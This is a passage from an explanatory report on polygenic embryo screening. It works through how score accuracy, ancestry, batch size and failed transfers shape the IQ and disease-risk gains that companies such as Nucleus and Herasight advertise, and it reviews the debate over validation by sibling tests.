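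The result is promising, but the network used only the 50 strongest variants for each disease and ancestry group, and it was not compared with a full polygenic score that uses millions of variants. A related method in *Beyond Discrete Ancestry Groups* (Li and Cui, 2026) had the best average result on 10 of 18 tasks, but those tasks involved predicting how cancer patients would fare from molecular measurements, so they provide no evidence about scoring embryos.

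### What a company can do for a poorly covered customer

A company can first recalibrate the score, which usually starts with recentring, or rescaling scores against the customer's own group instead of Europeans. Suppose the variants that raise a disease score are more common in one group, so its average score is one standard deviation above the European average, even though 10% of people get the disease in both groups. With a liability R² of 10% and no recentring, an average member of that group would be told their risk is about 15%. Smit and colleagues adjusted scores for ancestry before comparing high scorers with everyone else in one American biobank.

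Recentring fixes the average risk but does not restore the lost accuracy. If the score keeps 24% of its R², its liability R² in the new group is 2.4%. A company that recentres the scores but still assumes 10% will give these risks:

| Customer's recentred score | Reported risk | Risk supported by the score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations below average | 2% | 5% |
| Average | 9% | 10% |
| 2 standard deviations above average | 25% | 16% |

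Both sets of risks average 10% across the group, so checking the average would not reveal the problem. The company also has to use the lower R² in its calculation, which moves every prediction closer to the average. The predictions are then calibrated, but the score is still worse at distinguishing people at higher risk from those at lower risk. Recentring shifts the scores of all of a couple's embryos by nearly the same amount, so it can't improve their ranking.

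Only better weights can improve how well the score ranks people. A company can retrain its score on people whose ancestry is closer to the customer's, but for many groups the data do not exist yet. The Ugandan BMI result shows how inaccurate a score can still be after a study of 5.1 million people.

Widening the prediction interval to reflect lower accuracy is honest but conveys little. For IQ, the 95% interval is about 28 points either side of the prediction at an R² of 10% and 29 points at 2.4%, so a parent would hardly notice that the score had lost three-quarters of its R². It is more useful to report the uncertainty in how much accuracy the score retains. Herasight's estimate for East Asian American children was 59% of the European effect, but with 136 children the 95% interval runs from about 13% to 105%. For South Asian American children the estimate was 88%, but with only 42 children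 the interval runs from about 8% to 168%.

The company can also refuse to sell the score to that customer. This is reasonable when nobody has tested the score in a similar group, or when the interval is so wide that the score might be useless. The couple could still buy tests for chromosome errors or single-gene disorders.

### Embryos of mixed ancestry

If one parent is European and the other East Asian, a score trained on Europeans should predict the differences between embryos that come from the European parent about as well as it would in a European family. It should predict the differences that come from the East Asian parent less well.

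The overall loss can be estimated if both parents contribute equally to the spread of the embryos' scores:

1. The score keeps 37% of its R² in East Asian ancestry, so it keeps √0.37 = 61% of its effect.
2. Averaged over the two parents, the effect is (100% + 61%) / 2 = 80% of its European size.
3. Squaring that gives 65% of R².

The same calculation with the 24% figure for African ancestry gives about 56%. These estimates are rough because part of the accuracy lost between groups may come from differences in their environments, whereas a couple's children will grow up in one home. The estimates also use averages over many traits, and a score for cognition would probably do worse than average.

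When parents come from different ancestry groups, the average score for their embryos should lie about halfway between the two groups' averages. A company that uses only the European average will report the wrong percentages for every embryo, although the embryos' ranking will stay the same.

Scores are harder to correct when a parent has mixed ancestry. An African American or Latino parent's chromosomes are patchworks, so at a given place one embryo may inherit a stretch of European origin and its sibling a stretch of African origin. A marker can differ between those stretches because it is more common in one population, even though the causal variant is the same in both. The score will then wrongly favour one embryo, and recentring it with a single number for the whole genome won't correct the error.

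For families of mixed ancestry, a company would need to identify the ancestry of each stretch of DNA and use weights suited to it. Wang, Lin and colleagues suggest that local ancestry might explain portability better than a genome-wide distance does. There is little evidence for these families, and Alemu and colleagues left people of American ancestries out of their analysis because their mixtures were too complex.

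## Turning accuracy into what a customer gains

A couple choosing an embryo wants to know how much the choice is likely to change for their child. A δ of 0.36 or a liability R² of 21% is little help with that on its own. The answer depends on the score's accuracy within families, how many embryos they have and, for a disease, how common it is.

### The gain from picking the highest score

The expected gain is the average difference between the chosen embryo and one picked at random from the same batch. For a trait such as IQ or height, the formula is:

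expected gain = i × δ × SD ÷ √2

SD is the trait's standard deviation in the population, 15 points for IQ. The √2 is there because scores vary less among siblings than among strangers. The remaining term, i, is how many standard deviations above the mean the highest of n random draws from a bell curve falls, on average. It is 1.16 for five draws and 1.54 for ten.

Take five embryos and a δ of 0.355, the effect Herasight measured among UK Biobank siblings before correcting for the unreliable test:

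1. The embryos' scores have a standard deviation of 1 / √2 = 0.71.
2. The highest of the five is on average 1.16 × 0.71 = 0.82 above the batch's mean.
3. Each unit of score is worth 0.355 × 15 = 5.3 IQ points.
4. The expected gain is 0.82 × 5.3 = 4.4 points.

| Embryos | i | Gain in IQ points, δ = 0.355 | Gain in IQ points, δ = 0.44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
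| 5 | 1.16 | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 7.0 | 8.7 |

Going from five embryos to ten raises the gain by only about a third. In The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, Gusev calculates that ten embryos could add about ten months of schooling, and that another ten months would take 1,000 embryos. A better score helps more, because the gain is proportional to δ.

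Scores have improved a lot. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), Karavani and colleagues used breeding theory to derive the gains and checked them against large real families. In *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy* (2021), Lencz, Backenroth and colleagues put the resulting estimate for IQ at about 2.5 points. Gusev later estimated a gain from ten embryos of about 3.5 points with the best score then available and 6 points with the best he thought possible. The formula reproduces these two figures if δ² is 4.9% and 14%, respectively. For scale, he notes that one person's results on two IQ tests taken a month apart differ by 8 points on average.

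Herasight's score has an uncorrected δ² of 13%, just below the limit Gusev assumed, but Tan and colleagues' newer estimate puts that limit at about 19%.

### Nucleus's 14.3 points

Nucleus calculates that its Vitruvian model will find an average gap of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos and 10.8 among five. Both are gaps between the highest-scoring embryo and the lowest. The lowest score is on average as far below the batch's mean as the highest is above it, so the gap is twice the expected gain. That makes it possible to work out δ:

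- Ten embryos: δ = 14.3 / (2 × 1.54 × 15 / √2) = 0.44
- Five embryos: δ = 10.8 / (2 × 1.16 × 15 / √2) = 0.44

The two claims agree, and 0.44² is about 19%, the share of cognitive variation that Nucleus reported for the model. The expected gain is half the gap, or 7.2 points for ten embryos and 5.4 for five. Nucleus's own methodology also gives about 7.2 points over an average embryo, according to Radar Digital.

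Gusev criticised comparisons of this kind before Vitruvian existed. He argues in The Infinitesimal that a couple's real choice is between picking an embryo by score and picking one some other way, such as by how it looks under a microscope. No couple sets out to transfer the lowest-scoring embryo, so the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring embryos doesn't measure the benefit of any choice they would make.

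The 19% almost certainly includes the correction for an unreliable test. *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability* reports that, with the same correction, Herasight's combined δ across its two sibling samples is 0.448, practically the same as Nucleus's 0.44. If the 19% were uncorrected, Vitruvian would far outperform Herasight's score on similar siblings. It would also capture everything that Tan and colleagues think common variants contribute to cognitive test results, and real scores normally fall well short of that.

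If the 19% is corrected, the expected gain in underlying ability is 7.2 points. The gain on a test as short as UK Biobank's would be about 5.6 points, close to the 5.8 that follows from Herasight's uncorrected figure. On a full-length IQ test with a reliability of 0.95, it would be about 7 points.

Komando cites an outside estimate of about 5 points but doesn't name the analysis behind it. That estimate may be for a smaller batch, since Nucleus's own figures give 5.4 points for five embryos.

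### How little this settles for one child

An average gain leaves a great deal open for any particular child. The simplest case is two siblings, one of whom has the higher score. If δ is 0.355 and siblings' IQs have a correlation of 0.4, the chance that the one with the higher score also has the higher IQ can be worked out in four steps:

1. The difference between two siblings' scores has a standard deviation of 1.
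2. The difference between their IQs has a standard deviation of √(2 × (1 − 0.4)) = 1.10, counted in units of 15 points.
3. The correlation between the two differences is 0.355 / 1.10 = 0.32.
4. For bell curves, the chance that both differences point the same way is ½ + arcsin(0.32) / π, or about 60%.

A coin toss would be right 50% of the time. With Nucleus's δ of 0.44 and a sibling correlation of 0.5, the prediction would be right about 65% of the time.

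With a δ of 0.44, the highest-scoring of ten embryos would have a higher IQ than another embryo picked at random from the batch about 70% of the time. Even the lowest-scoring embryo, on average 14.3 points behind, would have a higher IQ than the highest-scoring one about 15% of the time. Nucleus's advertisements about picking the embryo with the highest IQ, to which the industry's watchdog objected, imply much more certainty than this.

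### From liability R² to disease risk

Disease risk needs a different calculation, based on the liability model. Choosing the embryo with the lowest score gives a lower expected liability, and so a lower chance of crossing the threshold for the disease.

Suppose a disease affects 10% of people, the score has a liability R² of 21% (Herasight's figure for type 2 diabetes), and a couple transfers the lowest-scoring of five embryos. The disease threshold is 1.28 standard deviations above average liability. The part of liability that the score captures has a standard deviation of √0.21 = 0.46 in the population and 0.46 / √2 = 0.32 among siblings. The lowest of five embryos is on average 1.16 × 0.32 = 0.38 below the couple's mean. Chosen embryos also vary slightly less in liability than random ones, with a standard deviation of 0.97. The threshold is therefore (1.28 + 0.38) / 0.97 = 1.71 standard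 deviations above their average, which corresponds to a 4.4% risk of disease.

The second and third columns show a much weaker score, with an R² of 5%, used on a common disease and on a rare one:

| | R² 21%, 10% of people affected | R² 5%, 10% affected | R² 5%, 1% affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 1.28 | 1.28 | 2.33 |
| Average fall in liability | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Standard deviation of liability | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
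| Distance to the threshold | 1.71 | 1.48 | 2.53 |
| **Risk after choosing** | **4.4%** | **7.0%** | **0.57%** |
| Absolute risk reduction | 5.6 points | 3.0 points | 0.43 points |
| Relative risk reduction | 56% | 30% | 43% |
| Couples screened per case avoided | 18 | 33 | 235 |

The same weak score gives a 43% relative reduction for the rare disease and 30% for the common one, but it prevents seven times as many cases of the common disease. A company that advertises only relative reductions will make its scores for rare diseases look like its best products.

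Schizophrenia affects at most 1% of people, and Lencz and colleagues considered a score for it with a liability R² of 8%. Choosing the lowest-scoring of five embryos cuts the risk by 52%, which raises the child's chance of never developing schizophrenia from 99% to 99.5%.

### "Greater than 50%"

Nucleus Genomics launched Origin by telling couples with five embryos to expect "a greater than 50% risk reduction" in common diseases such as Alzheimer's, diabetes and cancers. The company did not say in the press release that the reduction was relative, and gave no starting risks. The preprint, *Within- and Between-Family Validation of Nine Polygenic Risk Scores*, reports a relative reduction of 27% to 67%, depending on the disease, for couples of European ancestry with five euploid embryos (those with the normal number of chromosomes).

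The liability model shows how accurate a score must be to halve a risk with five embryos, assuming that any of them would lead to a birth:

| Share of people who get the disease | Liability R² needed to halve the risk |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 20% | 23% |
| 48.5% (Nucleus's average for hypertension) | 54% |

Origin's best score, for type 2 diabetes, has an R² of 22.9%. In a population where 10% of people get the disease, it would cut the risk by 58%, to 4.2%. Lifetime risk in the United States is closer to 20%, and there it would cut the risk by almost half, from 19.9% to 10.0%. The claim is therefore roughly right for diabetes as a relative reduction under good conditions.

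It cannot be right for hypertension, which is one of Origin's nine diseases but isn't named in the press release. No score comes close to an R² of 54%. With an R² of 15%, choosing among five embryos would lower the risk of hypertension from 48.5% to about 36%. The relative reduction is only 26%, but the absolute reduction is nearly 13 points, which is more than for diabetes. Relative figures can therefore make a score look less useful than it is, as well as more useful. A seller should give the risk with and without screening, so that a buyer can work out both reductions.

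The customer's gain also depends on ancestry. Nucleus's press release described Origin as forecasting risk "across diverse ancestries", and the preprint's abstract reports that the scores kept "significant statistical power" in non-European groups. But a score can be statistically significant and still quite inaccurate. Alemu and colleagues found that, on average across traits, scores kept only 24% of their R² in people of African ancestry. If the same were true of the diabetes score, the 58% reduction would shrink to about 31%.

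### Ruling out the worst embryo or choosing the best

All these figures assume that the couple transfers the embryo with the lowest score. Early embryo screening was instead used to find the few embryos at very high risk, as doctors do with adults. In the first published case, the couple's embryos in the top 2% of risk were set aside, but the couple then decided not to transfer any of the others.

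Lencz and colleagues compared the two strategies with five embryos. The first was to exclude any embryo in the top 2% of scores and pick at random from the rest. This lowered disease risk by less than 10% in relative terms when the liability R² was 10% or less, which they considered the upper limit for most diseases in 2021. Even at an R² of 30%, the reduction was only 20% for a disease affecting 1% of people and 3% for one affecting 20%. The second strategy, transferring the embryo with the lowest score, reduced the risk by more than 20% in every case they modelled, and by about half for diseases affecting 5% of people or fewer when the R² was 10%.

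Excluding only the riskiest embryos reduces risk so little because most people who get the disease don't have extreme scores. With a liability R² of 10% and a disease that affects 10% of people, only about 6% of those affected come from the top 2% of scores. Most couples also have no embryo in that range. Excluding more embryos reduces risk further until the exclusion covers somewhere between the top quarter and the top half of scores. Beyond that, many couples have no embryos below the cutoff, and in the model they then pick one at random.

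Turley and colleagues reached the same conclusion in *Problems with Using Polygenic Scores to Select Embryos* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2021), and showed how a careless comparison exaggerates the gain in education. According to their figures, as given in Eurofertile's *Polygenic Embryo Screening (PGT-P)*, comparing an embryo from the top fifth of scores with one from the bottom fifth is misleading because patients choosing among sibling embryos have that choice in fewer than 3% of cases. After they allowed for the embryos being siblings, the expected gain fell from 1.55 years of schooling to 0.53.

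The predictions for disease come from a model, because the first children chosen this way are still very young. As a partial check, Lencz and colleagues simulated embryos from randomly paired "virtual couples", using the genomes of about 2,500 people with and without schizophrenia and about 250 with and without Crohn's disease. Choosing the lowest-scoring of five embryos reduced the risk of either disease by up to about 45%, slightly less than the model predicted. This is probably because the simulated siblings' scores varied less than the model assumes, by about 4% for schizophrenia and 14% for Crohn's disease.

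### Why a small shift can halve a risk

Karavani and colleagues called the gains limited, and two years later many of the same researchers found large reductions in disease. The results are compatible because the same small shift can produce both. Lencz and colleagues illustrate this with IQ. If a score raises everyone's IQ by 2.5 points, hardly anybody will notice. But about a third of people with an IQ below 70 are between 67.5 and 70, so the shift reduces the number below 70 by about a third.

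In The Infinitesimal, Gusev considers such reductions partly an illusion, using body mass index as an example. In his simulation, using a BMI score to choose among ten embryos lowers BMI by about one point. If obesity means a BMI above 40, that one point cuts the risk of obesity by almost 45%, but a person with a BMI of 40 instead of 41 has nearly all the same health problems. With cancer the reduction is real, because a person either has a tumour or doesn't.

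Where a disease falls between these two examples affects how much a risk reduction is worth. Doctors diagnose hypertension and type 2 diabetes from cutoffs on blood pressure and blood sugar, so some of the "avoided" cases will be people just below the cutoff. Schizophrenia may be similar. Gusev cites a 2014 study in which polygenic scores were highest in people with the strictest diagnosis and fell steadily across milder ones. In his simulation of such a spectrum, an embryo chosen from ten or more siblings would have 0.3 to 0.4 times the risk of a severe illness, but most of those who avoided the severe form were still in the top 5% for liability. They would have a milder illness, which is a real benefit but not the one that "risk reduction" suggests.

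### Small batches and failed transfers

Few couples have ten embryos to choose from. Many transferred embryos fail to implant or end in miscarriage, even when their chromosomes are normal. A couple whose first choice fails goes on to their second, so their child often doesn't come from the embryo with the best score.

Klausner, Revital and colleagues (2026), in *PEStimate*, built a free online calculator that allows for the chance that a transferred embryo won't be born. They write that all earlier estimates, including the calculators offered by Genomic Prediction, Orchid and Herasight, assume that it will be. Genomic Prediction's calculator has a second problem, because it compares unrelated people instead of siblings. Using the average number of births doesn't fix the first problem. Risk falls steeply with the second and third potential baby and slowly after that, so cycles with fewer births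 than average lose more risk reduction than cycles with more births gain. Klausner and colleagues prove that using the average always overstates the relative reduction, and find that the error is substantial up to an average of four or five births per cycle.

The effect is easy to work out for five embryos that each have a 50% chance of being born if transferred. Leaving out couples who end up with no child, the chance that just one of the five could be born is 16%. It is 32% for two, 32% for three, 16% for four and 3% for all five. A score offers no choice at all in the first case, and the choice among two or three is modest. Averaging over the five cases gives the right-hand column below, which also covers ten embryos:

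| | Every transfer succeeds | Half of transfers fail |
|---|---|---|
| IQ gain, five embryos, δ = 0.44 | 5.4 points | 3.1 points |
| IQ gain, ten embryos, δ = 0.44 | 7.2 points | 5.2 points |
| Type 2 diabetes risk, five embryos (19.9% without screening) | 10.0% | 14.0% |

Origin's 50% reduction for diabetes becomes 30%, and the 7.2 points that Vitruvian offers with ten embryos become about 5. A couple who want two children will also use their second-best embryo, which further reduces the average gain per child.

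Older patients gain even less. For women over 42, fewer than 4% of IVF cycles lead to a birth, according to Lencz and colleagues, so they seldom have embryos to choose between. *Embryo selection*, a cost-benefit analysis based on 2016 scores, estimates how much such losses reduce the gain across a whole clinic. With the best score of the time, the expected gain from choosing among ten embryos was about 3 IQ points. After the analysis allowed for the eggs, embryos and pregnancies that patients lose, it was between 0.39 and 0.68 points.

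Choosing by score may also mean passing over the embryo that looks healthiest under the microscope. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* (2026) used a research model to compare the two methods for breast cancer risk, using embryos from couples being tested for serious inherited conditions. The embryos chosen by the two methods typically differed by only 10 to 12 points in score ranking. Differences between embryos mattered much less in families where the main risk came from a single strong mutation.

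Customers with a family history of a disease, however, gain more in absolute terms. Lencz and colleagues found that the relative reduction in risk hardly depends on whether a parent is ill, but the absolute reduction grows with the starting risk. For a disease that affects 5% of people, a child with one affected parent has a 10% risk. Choosing the lowest-scoring of five embryos, using a score with an R² of 10%, lowers that risk to 5.8%.

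Two of Klausner and colleagues' worked examples account for both failed transfers and family history. For a couple in which one partner has schizophrenia, screening an average of four embryos reduces the child's risk from 7.95% to 6.43%, or one case avoided for every 66 such couples. For a couple who have high type 1 diabetes scores and already have a child with the disease, choosing among five embryos cuts the next child's risk by about half, from 4.45% to 2.24%. The diabetes score has an R² of 25%, compared with the 7% assumed for schizophrenia.

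### Choosing on several traits at once

Most reports list many diseases and traits, but a couple can transfer only one embryo at a time. The embryo with the lowest diabetes score is unlikely to have the highest IQ score too. Advertised gains for each trait can't be added together, because each assumes the couple chooses on that trait alone.

Choosing on several scores at once reduces the expected gain on each trait, and the reduction is easy to calculate if the scores are independent and the couple adds them with equal weight. With k scores, each accounts for 1/k of the variance of the total, so the expected gain on each trait is the single-trait gain divided by √k. If a couple with ten embryos chooses on IQ and three other traits, the expected gain in IQ falls from 7.2 points to 3.6. For four diseases that each affect 10% of people, scored with an R² of 21%, choosing among five embryos lowers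 each risk to about 6.9%, compared with 4.4% when choosing on a single disease. The couple still gains more overall, because the four reductions add up to about 12 percentage points, compared with 5.6 for one disease. A combined index is therefore a reasonable product, as long as the company calculates each disease's risk reduction from the index and not from that disease's own score.

Real scores are correlated. Heart disease and diabetes tend to occur together, for example, so an index that includes both loses less on each than it would if they were independent. Klausner and colleagues write that no formula exists for choosing on several diseases at once and that their calculator handles only one. They suggest that comparing adult siblings in biobanks may be easier for now. Genomic Prediction used this approach in *Preimplantation Genetic Testing for Polygenic Disease Relative Risk Reduction*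 (2020), with 11,883 sibling pairs. Choosing siblings by the company's index lowered the risk of every disease tested, including diabetes, cancer and heart disease. The study supports the principle of choosing by an index, but choosing between two adult siblings is like choosing between two embryos that would both be born.

### Side effects on correlated traits

Choosing an embryo for its low risk of one disease can raise its risk of another if the two have a negative genetic correlation, meaning that variants that lower the risk of one tend to raise the risk of the other. Lencz and colleagues simulated this for pairs of equally common diseases. They assumed that the couple chose, from five embryos, the one with the lowest risk score for the first disease, and that the scores for both diseases had an R² of 10%. At a correlation of −0.1, which is typical of the few pairs with a negative correlation,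 the risk of the second disease rose by about 6% in relative terms if it affected 5% of people or fewer. At −0.3, the strongest negative correlation they found on record (between ulcerative colitis and chronic kidney disease), the rise was 22% for a disease affecting 1% of people and 11% for one affecting 20%. In every simulation, the risk of the first disease fell by more than the risk of the second rose.

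Selecting embryos for education is more worrying, because the genetic tendency towards more schooling has a correlation of 0.28 with genetic risk of bipolar disorder. Turley and colleagues pointed out this side effect, and Gusev estimates in The Infinitesimal that choosing the best of ten embryos for education would make bipolar disorder about 1.4 times as likely. If the starting risk is 1%, that is roughly one extra case per 250 children selected this way.

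Gusev's estimate assumes a perfect education score, so real scores would do less harm. It also uses a correlation measured among unrelated people, and Howe and colleagues found that some genetic correlations with education shrank towards zero within families. The true figure could therefore be well below 1.4.

IQ scores may carry less of this risk. In UK Biobank, siblings with higher scores on Herasight's predictor reported better health and had lower risks of several heart and metabolic diseases. But IQ also has a positive genetic correlation with autism (0.21 in the figures Gusev cites), and a company can check for side effects only on traits that somebody has measured. A seller could reasonably list, beside each expected gain, the change in risk for every other condition it offers scores for, since it already has the scores needed to calculate it.

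## Deciding whether sibling tests are enough without following children

The gains companies advertise are predictions. The first baby chosen by polygenic score, announced in 2021, is still in primary school, and no one will know until the 2070s how often children chosen this way get heart disease. Until then, buyers and regulators have to decide what other evidence to accept.

### Two meanings of "validated"

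Sellers say that researchers have validated embryo screening, and doctors say that nobody has. Part of the disagreement is over the word. Grebe, Khushf and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical utility of polygenic risk scores for embryo selection*, set out the position of the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) and define three terms:

- Analytical validity is how accurately a laboratory reads the DNA.
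- Clinical validity is how accurately a test identifies a condition. For an embryo score, the question is whether embryos with lower scores become people who get the disease less often.
- Clinical utility is whether using the test leaves people better off, once its risks are counted as well as its benefits.

A test can have clinical validity without clinical utility. A diabetes score might rank embryos correctly and still do harm overall if it persuaded many couples to go through extra rounds of IVF for a small gain. Sibling tests measure clinical validity, but most of what the professional societies ask for concerns clinical utility.

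### The case that sibling tests suffice

In *Reply to a fertility doctor concerning polygenic embryo screening* (2023), GeneSmith argues that validation should test whether embryos chosen by score will differ from embryos picked at random. Which genes each sibling inherits is random, so a sibling test is, in GeneSmith's words, "a randomized control trial for genes". The siblings have already lived long enough to fall ill, whereas a new trial would take decades to repeat the same randomisation and would add nothing to what we know about the score.

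Nathan Treff, chief scientific officer of Genomic Prediction, made the same case in a debate recorded for ASRM's *Journal Club Global*. He cited his company's study of about 12,000 pairs of adult siblings, in which choosing by genetics lowered disease rates. He argued that a clinic with two healthy embryos faces the same choice, which it currently makes by looking at them under a microscope.

Doctors already accept this kind of evidence for single-gene tests. ASRM considers it ethical to test embryos for single-gene mutations that only raise the risk of an adult disease. BRCA1 and BRCA2 mutations, for example, give a woman a lifetime breast cancer risk of about 70%. Doctors know this from studying adult carriers, not from following tested embryos into middle age. The important difference is that polygenic selection has a smaller effect. Lowering a 10% risk to 4.4% justifies less trouble and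 expense than avoiding a 70% risk.

A seller who relies on sibling tests also has to accept the ones that fail, and that would rule out some of what was on sale in 2025. Herasight found that its own osteoporosis score predicted less well within families. Herasight, which competes with Orchid and Genomic Prediction, also pointed out that Orchid had published sibling tests for only six of its 12 diseases. In a 2022 paper on Genomic Prediction's health index, the reduction in risk between siblings was not significantly different from zero for 11 of 20 diseases, though some of those results may only reflect a shortage of patients.

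Treff also overstated the accuracy of scores when he told the audience that the best predictors account for up to 70% of the variation in disease. That is about three times the liability R² of the best diabetes scores.

### What the professional societies ask for

The European Society of Human Genetics objected first, in *The use of polygenic risk scores in pre-implantation genetic testing* (Forzano, Antonova et al., 2021). The society wrote that nobody had tested the scores' effectiveness in embryos and that a proper study would take many years. ESHRE, the European society for fertility specialists, supported this position and added that prediction intervals are so wide that predictions for individuals are "highly unreliable". ACMG also opposes offering the test in clinics for now, as does ASRM in an opinion from December 2025.

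Grebe and colleagues come closest to the sellers' view. They call sibling studies the strongest potential evidence without a trial, but doubt that the results will hold if today's embryos grow up in a different environment or if parents treat a chosen child differently. They also suggest that the difficulty of running a trial "may be a sufficient argument against the procedure altogether". GeneSmith objects to this kind of reasoning because it would let critics reject a test for lacking evidence that nobody could collect.

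Some of the societies' arguments are weak or out of date. The spread of scores among siblings is about 71% of the spread among strangers, which weakens Forzano and colleagues' argument that embryos from one couple would differ too little for a score to be useful. The best diabetes scores now account for more than 20% of clinical variation, above the 5% to 10% that ASRM gives for scores. ESHRE is right about individuals, but a couple can gain on average from choosing an embryo by its score even when the result for their own child is very uncertain.

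Progress Educational Trust's *The clinical applicability of polygenic scores in PGT* argues that events can never prove a probabilistic score right or wrong. This is true for one child, but a score can be tested across thousands of children by comparing the number who fall ill with the number predicted. Because an individual customer will never find out whether the product worked, market pressure is unlikely to remove bad scores.

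A trial with disease as its outcome would need to be very large. Grebe and colleagues suggest type 1 diabetes as the best candidate, because it often starts in childhood and a trial might take only about ten years. According to ASRM, the disease affects 0.34% of Americans, and screening would cut the risk by a relative 35%, or 0.12 percentage points. A trial would need about 31,000 children in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. About 1,000 per group would be enough among couples who have high scores themselves and already have a diabetic child, for whom Klausner and colleagues estimated a fall in risk from 4.45% to 2.24%. That would still be a large trial, and many cases start after the age of ten.

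### Reading DNA from a few cells

Sibling tests use adults' blood or saliva, which gives plenty of DNA. A laboratory has only a few cells from an embryo, so the embryo's score may contain errors that a sibling test can't reveal. For this reason, Polyakov, Amor and colleagues (2022), in *Polygenic risk score for embryo selection*, considered the accuracy of embryo DNA tests "currently questionable", although they thought it might prove acceptable after more research.

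The obvious way to check an embryo's predicted genome is to compare it with the DNA of the child it became. In *Whole-genome risk prediction of common diseases in human preimplantation embryos*, Kumar and colleagues (2022) did this for ten children. They inferred each embryo's genome from its parents' DNA and a cheaper test on the embryo, much as Herasight does. Their predictions were 98.0% to 98.9% accurate for biopsies taken on day five, now the usual day, and slightly less accurate for those taken on day three.

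An accuracy percentage for the whole genome can make a method look better than it is, because it includes places where both parents have two copies of the same DNA letter. Every embryo must have two copies of that letter too, so those places are easy to predict. Only the places where siblings can differ affect how embryos are ranked.

Herasight's *ImputePGTA* reports results for those places. Its method starts from the routine chromosome test, which reads about 1/7,500 as much DNA as full-quality genome sequencing. Herasight checked the method on six children from four families, but only two of the children came from embryos tested with the sequencing method that most clinics now use. For those two, the method's polygenic scores differed from the children's true scores by 0.16 standard deviations on average.

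The effect of an error that size on a couple's choice can be estimated:

1. If the errors follow a bell curve, an average error of 0.16 means a standard deviation of about 0.20.
2. Siblings' true scores have a standard deviation of 0.71.
3. The correlation between measured and true scores among siblings is therefore about 0.71 / √(0.71² + 0.20²) = 0.96.
4. The expected gain falls by about 4%, so the 5.8 IQ points that Herasight's own score offers with ten embryos (at a δ of 0.355) would become 5.6 with data of this quality.

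Herasight itself estimates the loss at 5% to 10%. Both figures are small compared with what a couple loses when transfers fail, although an estimate based on two embryos could be far off.

Another worry is mosaicism, in which some of an embryo's cells have different chromosomes from the rest, so the biopsy may not match the part that becomes the baby. PGDIS, an international society for embryo testing, believes that a biopsy represents the rest of the embryo in nearly all cases and that laboratories report mosaicism too often. Mosaicism should also have a limited effect on a polygenic score, because an extra or missing chromosome distorts only that chromosome's contribution to the score.

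A company could settle this objection within a year or so by taking cheek swabs from children it had tested as embryos and comparing their scores with the stored embryo results. If 100 children's scores had a correlation of 0.96 with their embryo scores, the 95% interval would run from about 0.94 to 0.97. There are many suitable children, since 44% of American IVF cycles in 2019 included some genetic test of the embryos, according to ASRM's *The use of preimplantation genetic testing for aneuploidy* (2024). Grebe and colleagues want companies to report their genotyping accuracy.

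### IVF families and biobank volunteers

Biobank volunteers are not typical of IVF patients, and almost none of the siblings in the tests were conceived by IVF. Grebe and colleagues note that children conceived by IVF have more imprinting disorders, rare conditions in which the chemical marks that switch genes on and off are wrong. They take this as a sign that laboratory conditions can affect an embryo. In the ASRM debate, the fertility specialist Heather Huddleston added that some studies find poorer blood sugar control and slightly higher rates of hypertension in people conceived by IVF.

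Extra risk of this kind applies to every embryo in a batch, so it changes their absolute risks but not their ranking. Suppose IVF raised the risk of type 2 diabetes from 10% to 12%. Choosing the lowest-scoring of five embryos, using a score with a liability R² of 21%, would then reduce the risk to about 5.5%. That is a drop of 6.5 percentage points, compared with 5.6 without the extra risk. The ranking would become less accurate only if IVF changed the effects of individual variants, and these sources report no evidence of that.

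Researchers could test for it now, at least for some traits. Louise Brown, the first person conceived by IVF, was born in 1978, and Polyakov and colleagues report that up to 5% of children are now conceived with fertility treatment in countries that use it freely. If a height or BMI score had the same δ in pairs of IVF-born siblings as in other sibling pairs, that would remove most of the worry. Testing scores for diseases of old age would have to wait, since the oldest people conceived by IVF are still in their forties.

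The closest study of IVF patients is *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, by Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026). They tested a breast cancer score on 184 Chinese sisters, 74 of whom had had the disease, and found an AUC of 0.60 (95% interval 0.52 to 0.68). They then scored 1,722 embryos from their own clinic. The work shows that the method can be applied to real patients' embryos, but the sister sample was too small to establish how accurate the score is, and none of the embryos' health outcomes are known.

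### Adults born in the 1950s and children born in the 2020s

UK Biobank's volunteers were born between the late 1930s and 1970. Polyakov and colleagues argue that children conceived today will live in a radically different environment, so the scores are likely to be invalid for them. GeneSmith accepts that this could happen and gives the example of a gene that makes people taller only if they get enough to eat. The gene would affect height in South Korea but have little or no effect among North Koreans born during the 1990s famine.

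Some evidence suggests that certain scores change more between generations than others. Herasight's cognitive score had nearly the same δ in middle-aged and older Britons (0.355) as in American children born in the 2000s (0.363), although the two groups took different tests and the American estimate is imprecise. By contrast, Mostafavi and colleagues found that a BMI score was 1.4 times as accurate in the youngest quarter of UK Biobank as in the oldest.

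A change of that size would reduce the benefit but not remove it. If the R² of a diabetes score fell from 21% to 10.5% by the time today's embryos reached middle age, choosing the lowest-scoring of five embryos would cut a 10% risk to 5.8% instead of 4.4%. The benefit would vanish only if the variants that raise risk today stopped affecting it altogether. This is easier to imagine for schooling, which depends on how schools select pupils, than for diabetes.

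Following chosen children would not solve the problem of cohort change. Grebe and colleagues concede that even if a trial found a lower rate of type 1 diabetes in ten years' time, nobody could be certain that a score built then would still work ten years later. A heart disease study of children born in 2027 would report in the 2070s, and the couples using its results would have children who live into the twenty-second century. Cohort change is therefore a reason to be cautious about any long-range prediction, but a weak reason to prefer a trial to a sibling test.

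Companies could estimate roughly how large the problem is by splitting their sibling tests by decade of birth and publishing δ for each. A score whose δ held steady from the 1940s to the 1960s would deserve more trust. But no data can show how well doctors will treat diabetes or Alzheimer's disease in 2080. A cure would make even the most accurate score for that disease useless, which gives parents a reason to put more weight on diseases that start early.

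### What parents do with the numbers

A sibling test compares two people who were both born, so it can't measure what couples do when they see their embryos' scores. The societies' request for new evidence is strongest on this point.

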